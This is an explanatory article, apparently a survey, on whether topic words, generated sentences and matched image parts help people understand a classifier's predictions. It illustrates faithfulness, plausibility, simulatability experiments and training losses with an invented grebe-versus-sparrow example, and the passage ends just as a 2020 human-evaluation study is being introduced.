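# Do explanations in words, sentences or object parts help people understand a model's predictions?

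## What are auxiliary explanations, and what counts as understanding a prediction?

An auxiliary explanation is an output that a machine-learning model gives alongside a prediction to explain it. It can be a few words, a sentence of justification, or parts of an object in a picture. Developers hope to use it to find a model's faults, and users hope to learn when to rely on the model. Sun (2026) begins a survey of the field with these two uses in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Experiments can test whether such explanations help people understand a prediction better, once the experimenter has defined "understanding". Some experimenters have asked participants to predict the model's output, others to catch its mistakes or make better decisions with its help, and others to say how well they felt they understood. Results differ between these measures, so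 the terms need to be defined first.

### Three explanations for one bird

The running example is an invented classifier. It sorts photographs into two species: the western grebe, a long-necked diving bird of lakes, and the clay-coloured sparrow, a small brown bird of scrubland. Someone gives it a photograph of a bird on a lake. It returns "western grebe", and along with that:

- topic words: *water, lake, swim, float, wave*;
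- a sentence: "This bird has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye";
- a matched part: a rectangle around the folded wing, next to a patch from a training photograph of a grebe.

All of these have counterparts in real systems. Topic words are a short list of words that stand for a theme a model has found in text or tied to its internal units. In *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) took topic words from people's descriptions of video clips (one list is "grass, field, yard, run, garden") and then looked for the units in a video-captioning network that contributed most to each theme. A reader will assume these words name what the model found in the picture.

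The sentence is a free-text explanation, a justification that the model writes before or after its answer. Its wording follows an example in *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016), whose system wrote sentences about photographs of 200 bird species. A reader will take the sentence as a list of visible features that distinguish this species from others.

The rectangle is based on ProtoPNet, a network that *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced for the same bird photographs. The patch from the training photograph is a part prototype. The reader takes the rectangle and the patch together to mean that the two wings look alike and that this likeness counted towards "grebe". For models that classify text, the nearest equivalent is a set of input words highlighted as the basis of the prediction.

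### Where the explanation comes from

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels, and in a neural network that function has a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples with known labels, computes a loss (a number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels) and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it. An ordinary loss depends only on the outputs and the labels, so the network can learn any regularity in the training photographs that lowers the loss, including one that has nothing to do with birds.

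Waterbirds is a standard dataset for this problem. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes it as birds cut out of one photo collection and pasted onto backgrounds from another, so that 95% of the waterbirds (grebes among them) appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports that the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A rule that used only the background would therefore get 95% of the training images right.

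Real networks are not quite that extreme. After ordinary training, the network that Roder and Schweighofer tested was right on 93.6% of test photographs overall, but on only 74.9% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they left the mismatched photographs out of training, the two figures fell to 68.4% and 33.4%. Qwen3-VL, a large general-purpose vision-language model, was right on only 70.6% in its worst combination, even when they instructed it to ignore the background.

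How an explanation is produced can affect whether it reveals or hides such a habit. A post-hoc method is applied to a trained classifier without changing it. LIME, a well-known example, makes many altered copies of one input (by hiding pieces of a picture, for instance), records the classifier's output for each, and fits a small, readable model to the results. Alternatively, a network can be designed to produce explanations itself, which *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) calls an intrinsic method. This often involves joint training, with one loss for the prediction and another for the explanation.

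The line between joint training and post-hoc explanation is not always clear. Ras and colleagues classify the 2016 bird sentences as joint training. But Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, counts captions that a second model writes from a classifier's internal features as post-hoc, and the bird sentences are produced in much the same way. It is more useful to know the order in which a model predicts and explains. Sun distinguishes models that predict and then explain, models that explain and then predict from the explanation, and models that generate both together.

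The bird sentence belongs to the predict-then-explain group, because Hendricks and colleagues feed the predicted species into the sentence generator before it writes "red eye". The matched wing, by contrast, contributes to the prediction, because ProtoPNet predicts by weighting and adding up similarity scores, including the one between the wing and the prototype. Topic words fall somewhere between, since the network of Dong and colleagues uses the same internal features for both the topics and the captions, but the captions do not depend on the topic list itself.

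### Faithful and plausible

Two common terms for the quality of an explanation, "faithful" and "plausible", are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that many papers do not say which quality they mean.

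Suppose the invented classifier has learned to use only the background, as in Waterbirds, so it outputs "grebe" when there is water behind the bird and "sparrow" otherwise. The sentence about neck, beak and eye is then plausible but unfaithful. A birdwatcher would accept it because those are good reasons for calling a bird a western grebe, but the classifier didn't use them. Editing the photograph would show this, since changing the red eye to brown would leave the output as "grebe", while replacing the lake with a forest would change it to "sparrow". The topic words *water, lake, swim* come close to what determined the output, but the birdwatcher would find them implausible as a reason because a lake is not a feature of a bird.

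The matched wing is harder to judge. Its score entered the calculation, so it has a better claim to be faithful than the sentence does. But if the rectangle also includes a strip of rippled water along the bird's flank, and the ripples produced the high score, the reader has looked at the right region and drawn the wrong conclusion. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, found a similar mismatch in ProtoPNet. In one case, a person might have expected a prototype to represent something green, but the network had matched a dotted texture and the hue hardly mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be checked.

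A sentence can also describe the photograph incorrectly, which is a separate defect. If the grebe has turned its head away, no eye is visible, but a generator that has learned that grebes have red eyes may still write "red eye". In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in their own earlier system by adding a component that scores how well each phrase matches a region of the image. This makes the sentences more accurate about the bird, but it does not make them faithful to the network's reasoning. The researchers describe their aim as "rationalizations" that give evidence for a decision, as opposed to accounts of the network's internal activity.

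Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Sun notes that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers use proxies, such as inserting a word that changes the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Different proxies can give different results for the same model. It is probably best to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend.

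### Three things a person can understand

Faithful and plausible describe the explanation. What a reader gets out of it is another matter, and here the clearest scheme comes from Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. They went through 32 papers that had tested explanations on people and concluded that every quantitative measure of behaviour in them concerned one of three functions. For an input $X$:

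- $f(X)$ is the true answer, so $f$ is the true rule of the task;
- $g(X)$ is the model's prediction, so $g$ is the model's rule;
- $z(X)=\mathbb{1}[f(X)\neq g(X)]$ is the model error, equal to 1 where the prediction differs from the true answer and 0 elsewhere.

None of these involves a person, but a person has approximations of them, which Chen, Feng and colleagues write as $f^H$, $g^H$ and $z^H$. Understanding is how close an approximation is to the original. Five photographs are enough to distinguish the three for the grebe classifier with its water rule.

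| Photograph | True species, $f(X)$ | Model's output, $g(X)$ | Model error, $z(X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grebe on a lake | grebe | grebe | 0 |
| 2. The same grebe pasted in front of a forest | grebe | sparrow | 1 |
| 3. Sparrow in front of a forest | sparrow | sparrow | 0 |
| 4. The same sparrow pasted onto a lake | sparrow | grebe | 1 |
| 5. Photograph 1 with the red eye retouched to brown | grebe | grebe | 0 |

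A birdwatcher who knows nothing about the classifier can fill in the $f$ column correctly. For the $g$ column, this person would most likely assume that the classifier also identifies birds correctly, and would get three out of five. Someone who cannot tell a grebe from a sparrow, but has worked out that the classifier outputs "grebe" when there is water, gets all five outputs right but cannot tell which are mistakes. To fill in the $z$ column, a person needs both kinds of knowledge or a shortcut, such as a warning that the classifier fails when the bird and the scenery do not belong together.

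The number of labels matters when interpreting experiments. If a classifier chooses only between "grebe" and "sparrow", anyone who knows that it answered "grebe" and was wrong also knows that the bird is a sparrow. With 200 species, knowing that the model is wrong still leaves 199 candidates.

It also matters who is looking. Chen, Feng and colleagues distinguish emulation tasks, where people already know the true answers and the model imitates them, from discovery tasks, where people don't know the answers, such as spotting fake hotel reviews or predicting who will reoffend. They regard these as the ends of a scale. Naming birds is close to emulation for an ornithologist, who needs no explanation to see that an output is wrong, and close to discovery for most other people. Their paper also includes a theorem about what explanations can add in each case, which depends on what the person already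 knows about the task.

### How experiments measure it

Five measures cover nearly all the experiments with people.

| Measure | What the participant does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output, which the experimenter hides | $g$ |
| Counterfactual simulation | Predicts the output for an altered input, or alters an input to change the output | $g$ |
| Error detection | Sees the output and judges whether it is right | $z$ |
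| Decision accuracy | Gives a final answer of their own with the output in view | $f$, and also $z$ if there are only two labels |
| Self-rating | Says how well they understand the model | None of the three |

The two simulation tasks measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output. (Lipton's stricter definition requires a model simple enough for a person to work through every step of its calculation in reasonable time.) *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) hid the output from participants so that they had to infer it from the explanation. An explanation can also give away the answer, for example by beginning "This is a western grebe because".

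A subtler problem is that participants can predict a model's output from prior knowledge. The ordinary Waterbirds network is right on 93.6% of the test photographs, so a participant who names the correct type of bird every time will match the network's prediction 93.6% of the time without having learned anything about it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* avoided this problem by using a task in which neither domain knowledge nor visual intuition helped. A more common remedy is to report the simulatability gain, which is the accuracy people reach with the explanation minus the accuracy they reach without it.

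Counterfactual simulation is harder to pass using prior knowledge alone. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version in which participants see an input, the output and the explanation, then predict the output for a changed input. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants change the input themselves to try to get a different prediction. Altered inputs are informative, as the grebe example shows. A reader who believed the sentence about neck, beak and eye would wrongly expect the model to output "grebe" for photograph 2, while one who went by *water, lake, swim* would predict correctly.

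Counterfactual questions also take more work to answer. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of recommendations for groups of people, participants spent around 113 seconds on a counterfactual question, about 50 on a plain prediction and under 40 on spotting an error. They were least accurate on the counterfactuals and most accurate at spotting errors. However, the error questions offered two answers while the others offered four or more, so a guess was more likely to be right, and the raw percentages from the different measures can't be compared directly.

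Experimenters often measure error detection by recording when participants follow the model and when they overrule it. Accepting a wrong output counts as overreliance. Decision accuracy seems to matter most in practice, but it is also the easiest measure to misread, because participants who are worse at the task than the model can raise their score by copying it without understanding its predictions.

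A better score also doesn't show that the explanation was faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the wrong answers, but every highlight would still misrepresent the model's reasons. In the table's terms, users would have learned something about $z$ but nothing true about $g$.

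Self-ratings measure perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understand. Chen, Feng and colleagues leave subjective measures out of their scheme, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports its ratings separately from its test scores, as judgements rather than demonstrated ability. A participant could read the red-eye sentence, find it sensible and honestly tick "I understand how this classifier works", but still get photographs 2 and 4 wrong.

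## How are models trained to give words, sentences or parts with a prediction?

For joint training, Ras and colleagues combine the prediction loss and the explanation loss in one general formula:

$$\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(y_n,y')+\mathcal{L}(e_n,e')\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is all the adjustable parameters, and $\arg\min$ means that training looks for the values of $\theta$ that make the expression after it as small as possible. There are $N$ training examples, indexed by $n$. For each example, $y_n$ is the correct label, $y'$ is the network's prediction, $e_n$ is the correct explanation and $e'$ is the network's explanation. Each $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for one of these pairs, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much the prediction counts relative to the explanation.

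Without the weight, training would tend to improve the sentence at the expense of the label, because the two losses can differ greatly in size. A classifier that gives the right species a probability of 0.9 has a loss of $-\ln 0.9\approx 0.11$. A generator that gives each word of a ten-word sentence a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 6.9, because the words' losses add up.

The total is low when the predictions match the labels and the explanations match their targets. The formula doesn't compare an explanation with the way the network reached its prediction. Whether the two are connected depends on the network's architecture, which varies a good deal between designs.

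### Words

Dong and colleagues found their topic words by joining people's descriptions of each video clip (around 40 per clip) into one document and running latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They set the number of topics to 100, so each clip had a list $\mathbf{s}$ of 100 zeros and ones, with a 1 for every topic in its descriptions.

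Their explanation loss ties the network's hidden units to this list:

$$L_I=\Big\|f\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{v}_i\Big)-\mathbf{s}\Big\|_2^2$$

In this formula, $\mathbf{v}_i$ holds the hidden features for frame $i$ of the $n=28$ frames sampled from a clip, and $f$ is a small two-layer network that predicts the topics from the average of those features. The loss is low when the topics are easy to predict from the features. If $f$ just copied its input, the features would replicate the topic list and the captions might get worse. If $f$ were very complex, it could predict a topic by combining many units, and no single unit would mean anything to a reader. Dong and colleagues gave this loss a weight of 0.1, which is equivalent to $\alpha=10$ in the general formula.

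After training, the researchers switched off each unit in turn and matched each topic with the unit whose removal lowered that topic's predicted score most. Some units responded to several topics, but the researchers kept only one topic per unit for simplicity, so a label such as "dog" can leave out part of what a unit responds to.

This search measures a unit's effect on the predicted topics, not on the caption. Dong and colleagues tested the effect on captions more directly with 20 test videos that had inaccurate captions. For each video, they supplied a missing topic, such as "polar bear", and raised the activity of the units tied to it. They then adjusted the network on the first half of the video so that it would produce the raised activity by itself. The captions for the second half improved in 17 of the 20 cases, which suggests that the units influence the caption. The extra loss didn't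 harm the captions in general, as BLEU, a score for overlap with human wording, rose from 0.416 to 0.446.

Models that highlight words need a different design. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together on beer reviews. The generator reads the whole review and selects some of its words. The encoder then predicts the reviewer's rating from those words alone. For a review that gives appearance five stars, the generator might select "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

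Nobody told the generator which words to select. In place of a comparison with human highlights, the researchers used a penalty on the selection itself:

$$\Omega(\mathbf{z})=\lambda_1\|\mathbf{z}\|+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

Each $z_t$ is 1 if the generator selects word $t$ and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the selected words, and the second counts the places where a selection starts or stops. The six words about the colour of the beer form one phrase in the middle of a review, so they have two such places, while six scattered words would have twelve. With $\lambda_2=2\lambda_1$, as in the main experiments, the penalty is $10\lambda_1$ for the phrase and $30\lambda_1$ for the scattered words. The full loss also includes the squared error of the predicted rating, which discourages the generator from leaving out words the encoder needs.

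A word is either selected or not, so ordinary training can't pass small adjustments back through the selection. Lei and colleagues therefore sampled a few selections for each review, computed the loss for each and made low-loss selections more probable. The trained generator selected about 14% of the words for appearance, and 96.3% of these were in sentences that human annotators had marked as about appearance. A comparison model based on attention weights reached 80.6%. *CREST* (2023) describes this pair of networks as the traditional framework for the task.

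The 96.3% figure shows that the highlighted words are about the right subject. The model's design is a stronger reason to consider them faithful, because the encoder has no access to the rest of the review. But the generator processes the whole review, and the highlights don't show why it selected these words over others.

### Sentences

The model that generates Hendricks and colleagues' bird sentences receives image features and the predicted species. Its training combines two losses. The relevance loss rewards the model for giving high probability to each next word of a human-written sentence about the photograph. Used alone, this loss would allow sentences that fit many species, such as one about a white bird with grey wings.

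The discriminative loss is meant to prevent that. During training, the generator produces a sentence, and a separate classifier predicts the species from the sentence alone. The generator's reward increases with the probability the classifier gives to the correct species. The classifier was right on only 22% of unseen human sentences, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among 200 species, but Hendricks and colleagues found it good enough to train with.

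The reward is higher for sentences that make the species recognisable. Mentioning a red eye increases the reward because this feature helps to distinguish western grebes from other birds, whether or not the image classifier used the eye.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to text and compared explaining before predicting with predicting before explaining. The model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a premise in which an adult holds a stick contradicts a hypothesis in which the adult walks away empty-handed. The researchers collected human explanations for a dataset of 570,000 such pairs.

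In the predict-then-explain model, a classifier chooses the label, and a generator then writes the explanation from the same features and the label. The training loss is $\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$, and $\alpha=0.6$ gave the best validation accuracy. In the explain-then-predict models, one network writes an explanation from the two sentences, and a separately trained network predicts the label from the explanation alone.

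| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations, judged by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01% | – |
| Predict, then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Explaining after predicting the label barely lowered accuracy, but about two thirds of the explanations were wrong even where the label was right. Explaining first lowered accuracy by about two points and gave better explanations. Part of the improvement in explanations probably didn't come from the order, since Camburu and colleagues chose the settings of the predict-then-explain model for label accuracy and those of the other two models for the quality of their text.

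Explaining before predicting works on this dataset because the explanations tend to give away the answer. A network given only the human explanations predicted the right label 96.83% of the time. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) found in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that pipelines that explain first work less well on tasks that need reasoning and free-text explanations.

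In the basic version of the Generative Explanation Framework, described in *Towards Explainable NLP* (Liu, Yin and Wang, 2018), an encoder turns a product review into a list of numbers. From that list, a predictor estimates the overall rating and a generator produces short comments as explanations. The total loss is the sum of the predictor's and generator's losses. Liu and colleagues observed that the resulting explanations "seem to be independent of the predicted overall results".

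Their remedy uses another classifier, trained beforehand to predict the rating from human-written comments. It yields an "explanation factor":

$$EF=|\tilde p_{\text{classified}}-\tilde p_{\text{gold}}|+|\tilde p_{\text{classified}}-\tilde p_{\text{pred}}|$$

All three quantities are probabilities of the correct rating. The extra classifier gives $\tilde p_{\text{classified}}$ from the generated comments and $\tilde p_{\text{gold}}$ from the human ones, and the main predictor gives $\tilde p_{\text{pred}}$. Suppose the human comments yield 0.8 and the main predictor gives 0.9. Generated comments that yield 0.3 then have a factor of $0.5+0.6=1.1$, while those that yield 0.8 have a factor of $0+0.1=0.1$. Training multiplies the ordinary loss by this factor and adds the result to the total loss, so comments that point to a different rating increase the total more.

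*Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) strengthens the link between the label and the explanation in another way. It trains the generator to be as uncertain as possible about every word when the label is hidden, so the generator has to use the label to write a confident explanation.

Both methods link the sentence to the predicted label but not to the model's reasons for predicting it. A classifier that predicted "grebe" using only the water in the image could pass either test with a sentence about a red eye, because a red eye also indicates a grebe.

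In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) replaced the separate parts with a single model. They started from T5, a language model that takes text in and gives text out for every task and had already been trained on a large amount of web text. To get an explanation, they put the word "explain" in front of the input. For a film review that complains about the acting, the target output was "negative", followed by "explanation: the acting was terrible". Because the label and explanation formed one string, they could train the model with T5's ordinary loss for predicting the next piece of text. The same model could also train on examples that had only a label, which helps when few examples come with an explanation.

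### Current language models

Current language models, such as those behind chatbots, can explain their answers without an added generator or a special keyword. They produce text in small pieces called tokens, and each token depends on all the text before it. An explanation can therefore affect the answer only if it comes before the answer.

If the model answers "western grebe" and the user then asks why, the model's input already includes the answer when it writes the justification, so the justification can't have influenced the answer. Its wording depends on what the model has learned about how people justify such answers and on what it can still compute about the photograph.

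Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Users can ask for this in the prompt, and developers also train models to do it, often with reinforcement learning. In a common version, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write example explanations. When the reward depends only on the answer, it doesn't measure whether the text accurately describes the model's computation. Some products also show users a summary instead of the reasoning, and the summary can introduce more errors.

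A language model that reasons before it answers resembles the explain-then-predict models of Camburu and colleagues, except that their label network received only the explanation. After writing "the bird has a red eye", the language model can still use the original photograph, and it may base its answer on the water in the photograph instead of the eye. An experimenter can test for this by altering the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

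### Parts

ProtoPNet is the network that matched the wing in the grebe example. Chen and colleagues describe the four steps it uses to compute its similarity scores and its prediction.

1. A convolutional network turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. Each list describes a patch of the photograph.
2. The network holds ten prototypes for each species, which are lists of the same length. It computes the squared distance $d^2$ between each prototype and each of the 49 patches.
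3. It turns each distance into a similarity score, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. Only the highest score for each prototype counts.
4. It multiplies the scores by weights, adds them up for each species and converts the totals into probabilities.

In a small example, there are four patches and two species, with one prototype for each species. Each patch and prototype is represented by a list of two numbers. The wing prototype for the grebe is (0.8, 0.2), the head prototype for the sparrow is (0.4, 0.9), and $\epsilon$ is 0.01.

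| Patch | Features | $d^2$ to grebe wing | $d^2$ to sparrow head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| B | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| D | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.37 | 0.68 |

Patch A is closest to the grebe wing and scores $\ln(1.01/0.02)\approx 3.92$. Patch B is closest to the sparrow head and scores $\ln(1.10/0.11)\approx 2.30$. Chen and colleagues begin training with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. The grebe's total is then $3.92-0.5\times 2.30=2.77$ and the sparrow's is $2.30-0.5\times 3.92=0.34$, which gives the grebe a probability of about 92%. As an explanation, the user would see patch A next to the grebe wing, with the score of 3.92.

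Training needs only species labels, not annotations of parts such as wings or heads. Besides the usual prediction loss, one term pulls at least one patch of every photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and another pushes the patches away from prototypes of other species. Training then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that the prototype can be shown as part of a real picture. Finally, training adjusts the weights and drives the negative ones towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted little reasoning such as "it is a grebe because it does not look like a sparrow". In the miniature version, dropping the negative weights would lower the probability of "grebe" to about 83%.

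ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary version across six base networks, and with two of them it was slightly more accurate. Chen and colleagues also noticed that some prototypes had close matches from several species. These prototypes usually showed background, and a pruning step can remove them.

The picture shown to the user only loosely represents these scores. The network enlarges the 7-by-7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and draws the rectangle around the top 5% of values. But in a deep convolutional network, the numbers at one grid position can depend on pixels well outside that rectangle. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) used a human-centred analysis to study how viewers interpret the pictures.

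### Three arrangements and a toy network

These designs connect the explanation to the prediction in three ways.

| Arrangement | Designs | Can the explanation affect the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation feeds the prediction | Selected words in beer reviews, explain-then-predict, ProtoPNet | Yes, and the last step of the prediction uses nothing else |
| The explanation follows the prediction | Bird sentences, predict-then-explain, WT5, a chatbot's justification after its answer | No |
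| Both read a shared representation | Topic words for video, the basic version of the Generative Explanation Framework | No, but both may depend on the same features |

Reasoning written before an answer belongs partly in the top row, since the model can use the reasoning to produce the answer but can also bypass it. Some designs in the middle row also share features with the classifier, so they have the same problem as those in the bottom row.

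One network in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019) predicts both a diagnosis and an explanation from photographs of skin lesions. Its early layers produce a shared representation, which separate sets of layers then use to predict the diagnosis and the explanation. The training loss is a weighted sum of the losses for the two predictions.

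A toy network shows what can go wrong here. Its shared representation has two numbers: $h_1$ is 1 if there is water behind the bird and 0 otherwise, and $h_2$ is 1 if the bird has a red eye and 0 if the eye is brown. The network has two outputs:

$$P(\text{grebe})=\sigma(10h_1-5),\qquad P(\text{“It has a red eye”})=\sigma(10h_2-5)$$

The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. The network outputs either "grebe" or "sparrow", and writes either "It has a red eye" or "It has a brown eye". Suppose that in the training photographs every grebe is on water and has a red eye, and every sparrow is in front of a forest and has a brown eye. The network then gives the right label and the right sentence a probability of 0.993 each for every photograph, and both losses are about 0.007.

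| Photograph | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Label | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grebe on a lake | 1 | 1 | grebe | It has a red eye |
| Sparrow in front of a forest | 0 | 0 | sparrow | It has a brown eye |
| Grebe on a lake, eye retouched to brown | 1 | 0 | grebe | It has a brown eye |
| Grebe in front of a forest | 0 | 1 | sparrow | It has a red eye |

Retouching the eye changes the sentence but not the label, while moving the grebe to a forest changes only the label. The explanation loss stays at 0.007 in all four rows because the sentence always describes the eye correctly, even though the eye never influences the label. So a low explanation loss, even on new photographs, does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

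Real data can allow a model to base its label and its explanation on different evidence. Camburu and colleagues trained a network on the hypothesis alone, without the premise. It got 66 of 100 labels right by using telltale words, but when they trained it to write explanations, only about 7 of 100 were correct. They concluded that explanations are much harder to produce from shallow clues than labels are, which is a good reason to want explanations. But a network that produces both could still predict the label from telltale words and use the premise only for the explanation.

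Some evidence suggests that labels and explanations are linked in trained networks. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran two tests on T5-based models that produce a label and an explanation together. One test adds noise and checks whether the two outputs either both stay stable or both get worse. The other checks whether the parts of the input that matter for the label also matter for the explanation. The models did well on both tests, whereas the toy network would fail the second.

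Wiegreffe and colleagues call this association a necessary property of a faithful explanation, but it isn't sufficient. If the toy network's sentence depended on $h_1$ instead of $h_2$, it would write "It has a red eye" whenever there was water. The label and sentence would then depend on the same feature and always change together, but the sentence would still give the wrong reason.

### What human-written explanations record

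Most of the sentence models need explanations written by people, which are expensive. Ras and colleagues say suitable datasets are difficult and time-consuming to obtain, and that the generated explanations are sometimes inconsistent with one another. For e-SNLI, 6,325 crowd workers wrote one explanation for each sentence pair in the training set and three for each pair in the validation and test sets. *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, 2023) lists other datasets, including one with 290,000 multiple-choice questions about images and a rationale for each correct answer, and one with 77 hours of driving videos and descriptions and explanations of the driver's actions.

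Quality control adds to the work. Workers on e-SNLI first had to highlight the words they considered essential and then use at least half of them in the explanation. Some filled in a template that explained nothing, such as repeating the premise and adding that it implies the hypothesis. The researchers detected these explanations automatically and had 11% of all explanations rewritten. A sample of 1,000 still had an error rate of 9.62%, and 19.55% for pairs in which the premise implies the hypothesis. Other collections are worse. Narang and colleagues found that many explanations in CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, were poor or made no sense. For example, in a question about what one fills with ink to print, the explanation for the answer "printer" was "health complications".

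Even careful labels contain no information about the model that later trains on them. The e-SNLI workers saw the correct label before they wrote, so each explanation records how a person would justify that label. The bird sentences are further from an explanation, because their writers were describing photographs and were not asked why a bird belonged to its species. In Codella and colleagues' skin data, the "explanation" of an image is whichever of 47 groups a non-expert sorted the lesion into.

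Codella and colleagues argue that if a system's future users supply the training explanations, the system's explanations will suit their knowledge and vocabulary. This is a good reason to expect explanations that users can read and find sensible, but it gives no reason to expect faithful ones. Evaluations often favour plausibility over faithfulness too. Narang and colleagues asked crowd workers whether an explanation supported the predicted label, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation would pass that test.

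The workers' explanations used for training also do not cover the model's mistakes. The predict-then-explain generator of Camburu and colleagues receives the correct label during training, but the predicted label in use. When the prediction is wrong, the generator has to produce an explanation for a label that no worker explained for that input. In one of their examples, the model failed to account for the people in the premise facing the camera, and it wrongly predicted that the premise did not settle whether they were posing for a picture. The generated explanation was, taken by itself, a correct argument for that answer.

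## Do topic words and highlighted words help people understand a model?

A list of topic words is useful only if people can see a theme in it. Highlighted words are easier to read, but people may not be able to use them to predict what the model will do. Most experiments on either kind of explanation date from before 2022 and used models far smaller than today's, so they are mainly of historical interest.

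### Can people read topic words?

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced two tests. In the word-intrusion test, people see six words in random order and pick the one that doesn't belong. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that it doesn't stand out just because it is rare. Most people pick *apple* at once from *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, but can only guess when shown *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire*. The score is the share of people who pick the intruder.

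The topic-intrusion test checks whether topics fit a document. People see a title, the first few sentences and four topics of eight words each. Three of these are the topics with the largest shares of the document according to the model, and the intruder is a random topic with a small share. The score is

$$\mathrm{TLO}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(\log\theta_{*}-\log\theta_{s}\big)$$

where $S$ is the number of people, $\theta_{*}$ is the intruder's share of the document and $\theta_{s}$ is the share of the topic that person $s$ picked. The best possible score is 0. Someone who picks a topic with a share of 0.2 when the intruder's share is 0.002 contributes $\ln 0.01\approx -4.6$, so mistaking a major topic for the intruder costs more than mistaking a minor one.

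Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. One was latent Dirichlet allocation, the method that Dong and colleagues later used for their video topics. Eight crowd workers did each task. The researchers also measured statistical fit, which is the probability each model assigned to the words of documents it had not trained on.

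Models that fitted better tended to produce topics that were harder for people to interpret. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that often occur together, usually fitted best but had the worst results with people. The test itself may partly explain this, because an intruder from a closely related topic is hard to spot even when the list is good. Still, the researchers concluded that finer topics are less useful to people. Some lists were clear, such as *artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting*. In *committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis*, seven of the eight workers picked *taxis* as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words.

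Chang and colleagues suggested that a program might one day stand in for the human judges. Researchers have since built several, usually called coherence scores. A common type takes each pair of words in a list and compares how often the two occur together in a large collection of text with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w_i,w_j)=\log\frac{p(w_i,w_j)}{p(w_i)\,p(w_j)}$$

Suppose *dog* occurs in 2% of documents, *cat* in 1% and both together in 0.5%. By chance, they would occur together in only 0.02%, so the ratio is 25 and the pair's score is about 3.2. If *dog* and *apple* occur together no more often than chance, their score is 0. The list's score is the average over all pairs.

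Coherence scores are easy to compute, but like word intrusion, they measure whether the words belong together, not whether people can use them to predict a model's output. A perfectly coherent list can label a hidden unit that barely affects that output.

### Predicting a model before and after explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how much explanations improve people's predictions of a model. They used one classifier that sorted excerpts from film reviews into positive and negative, and another that predicted from a table of personal facts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five kinds of explanation:

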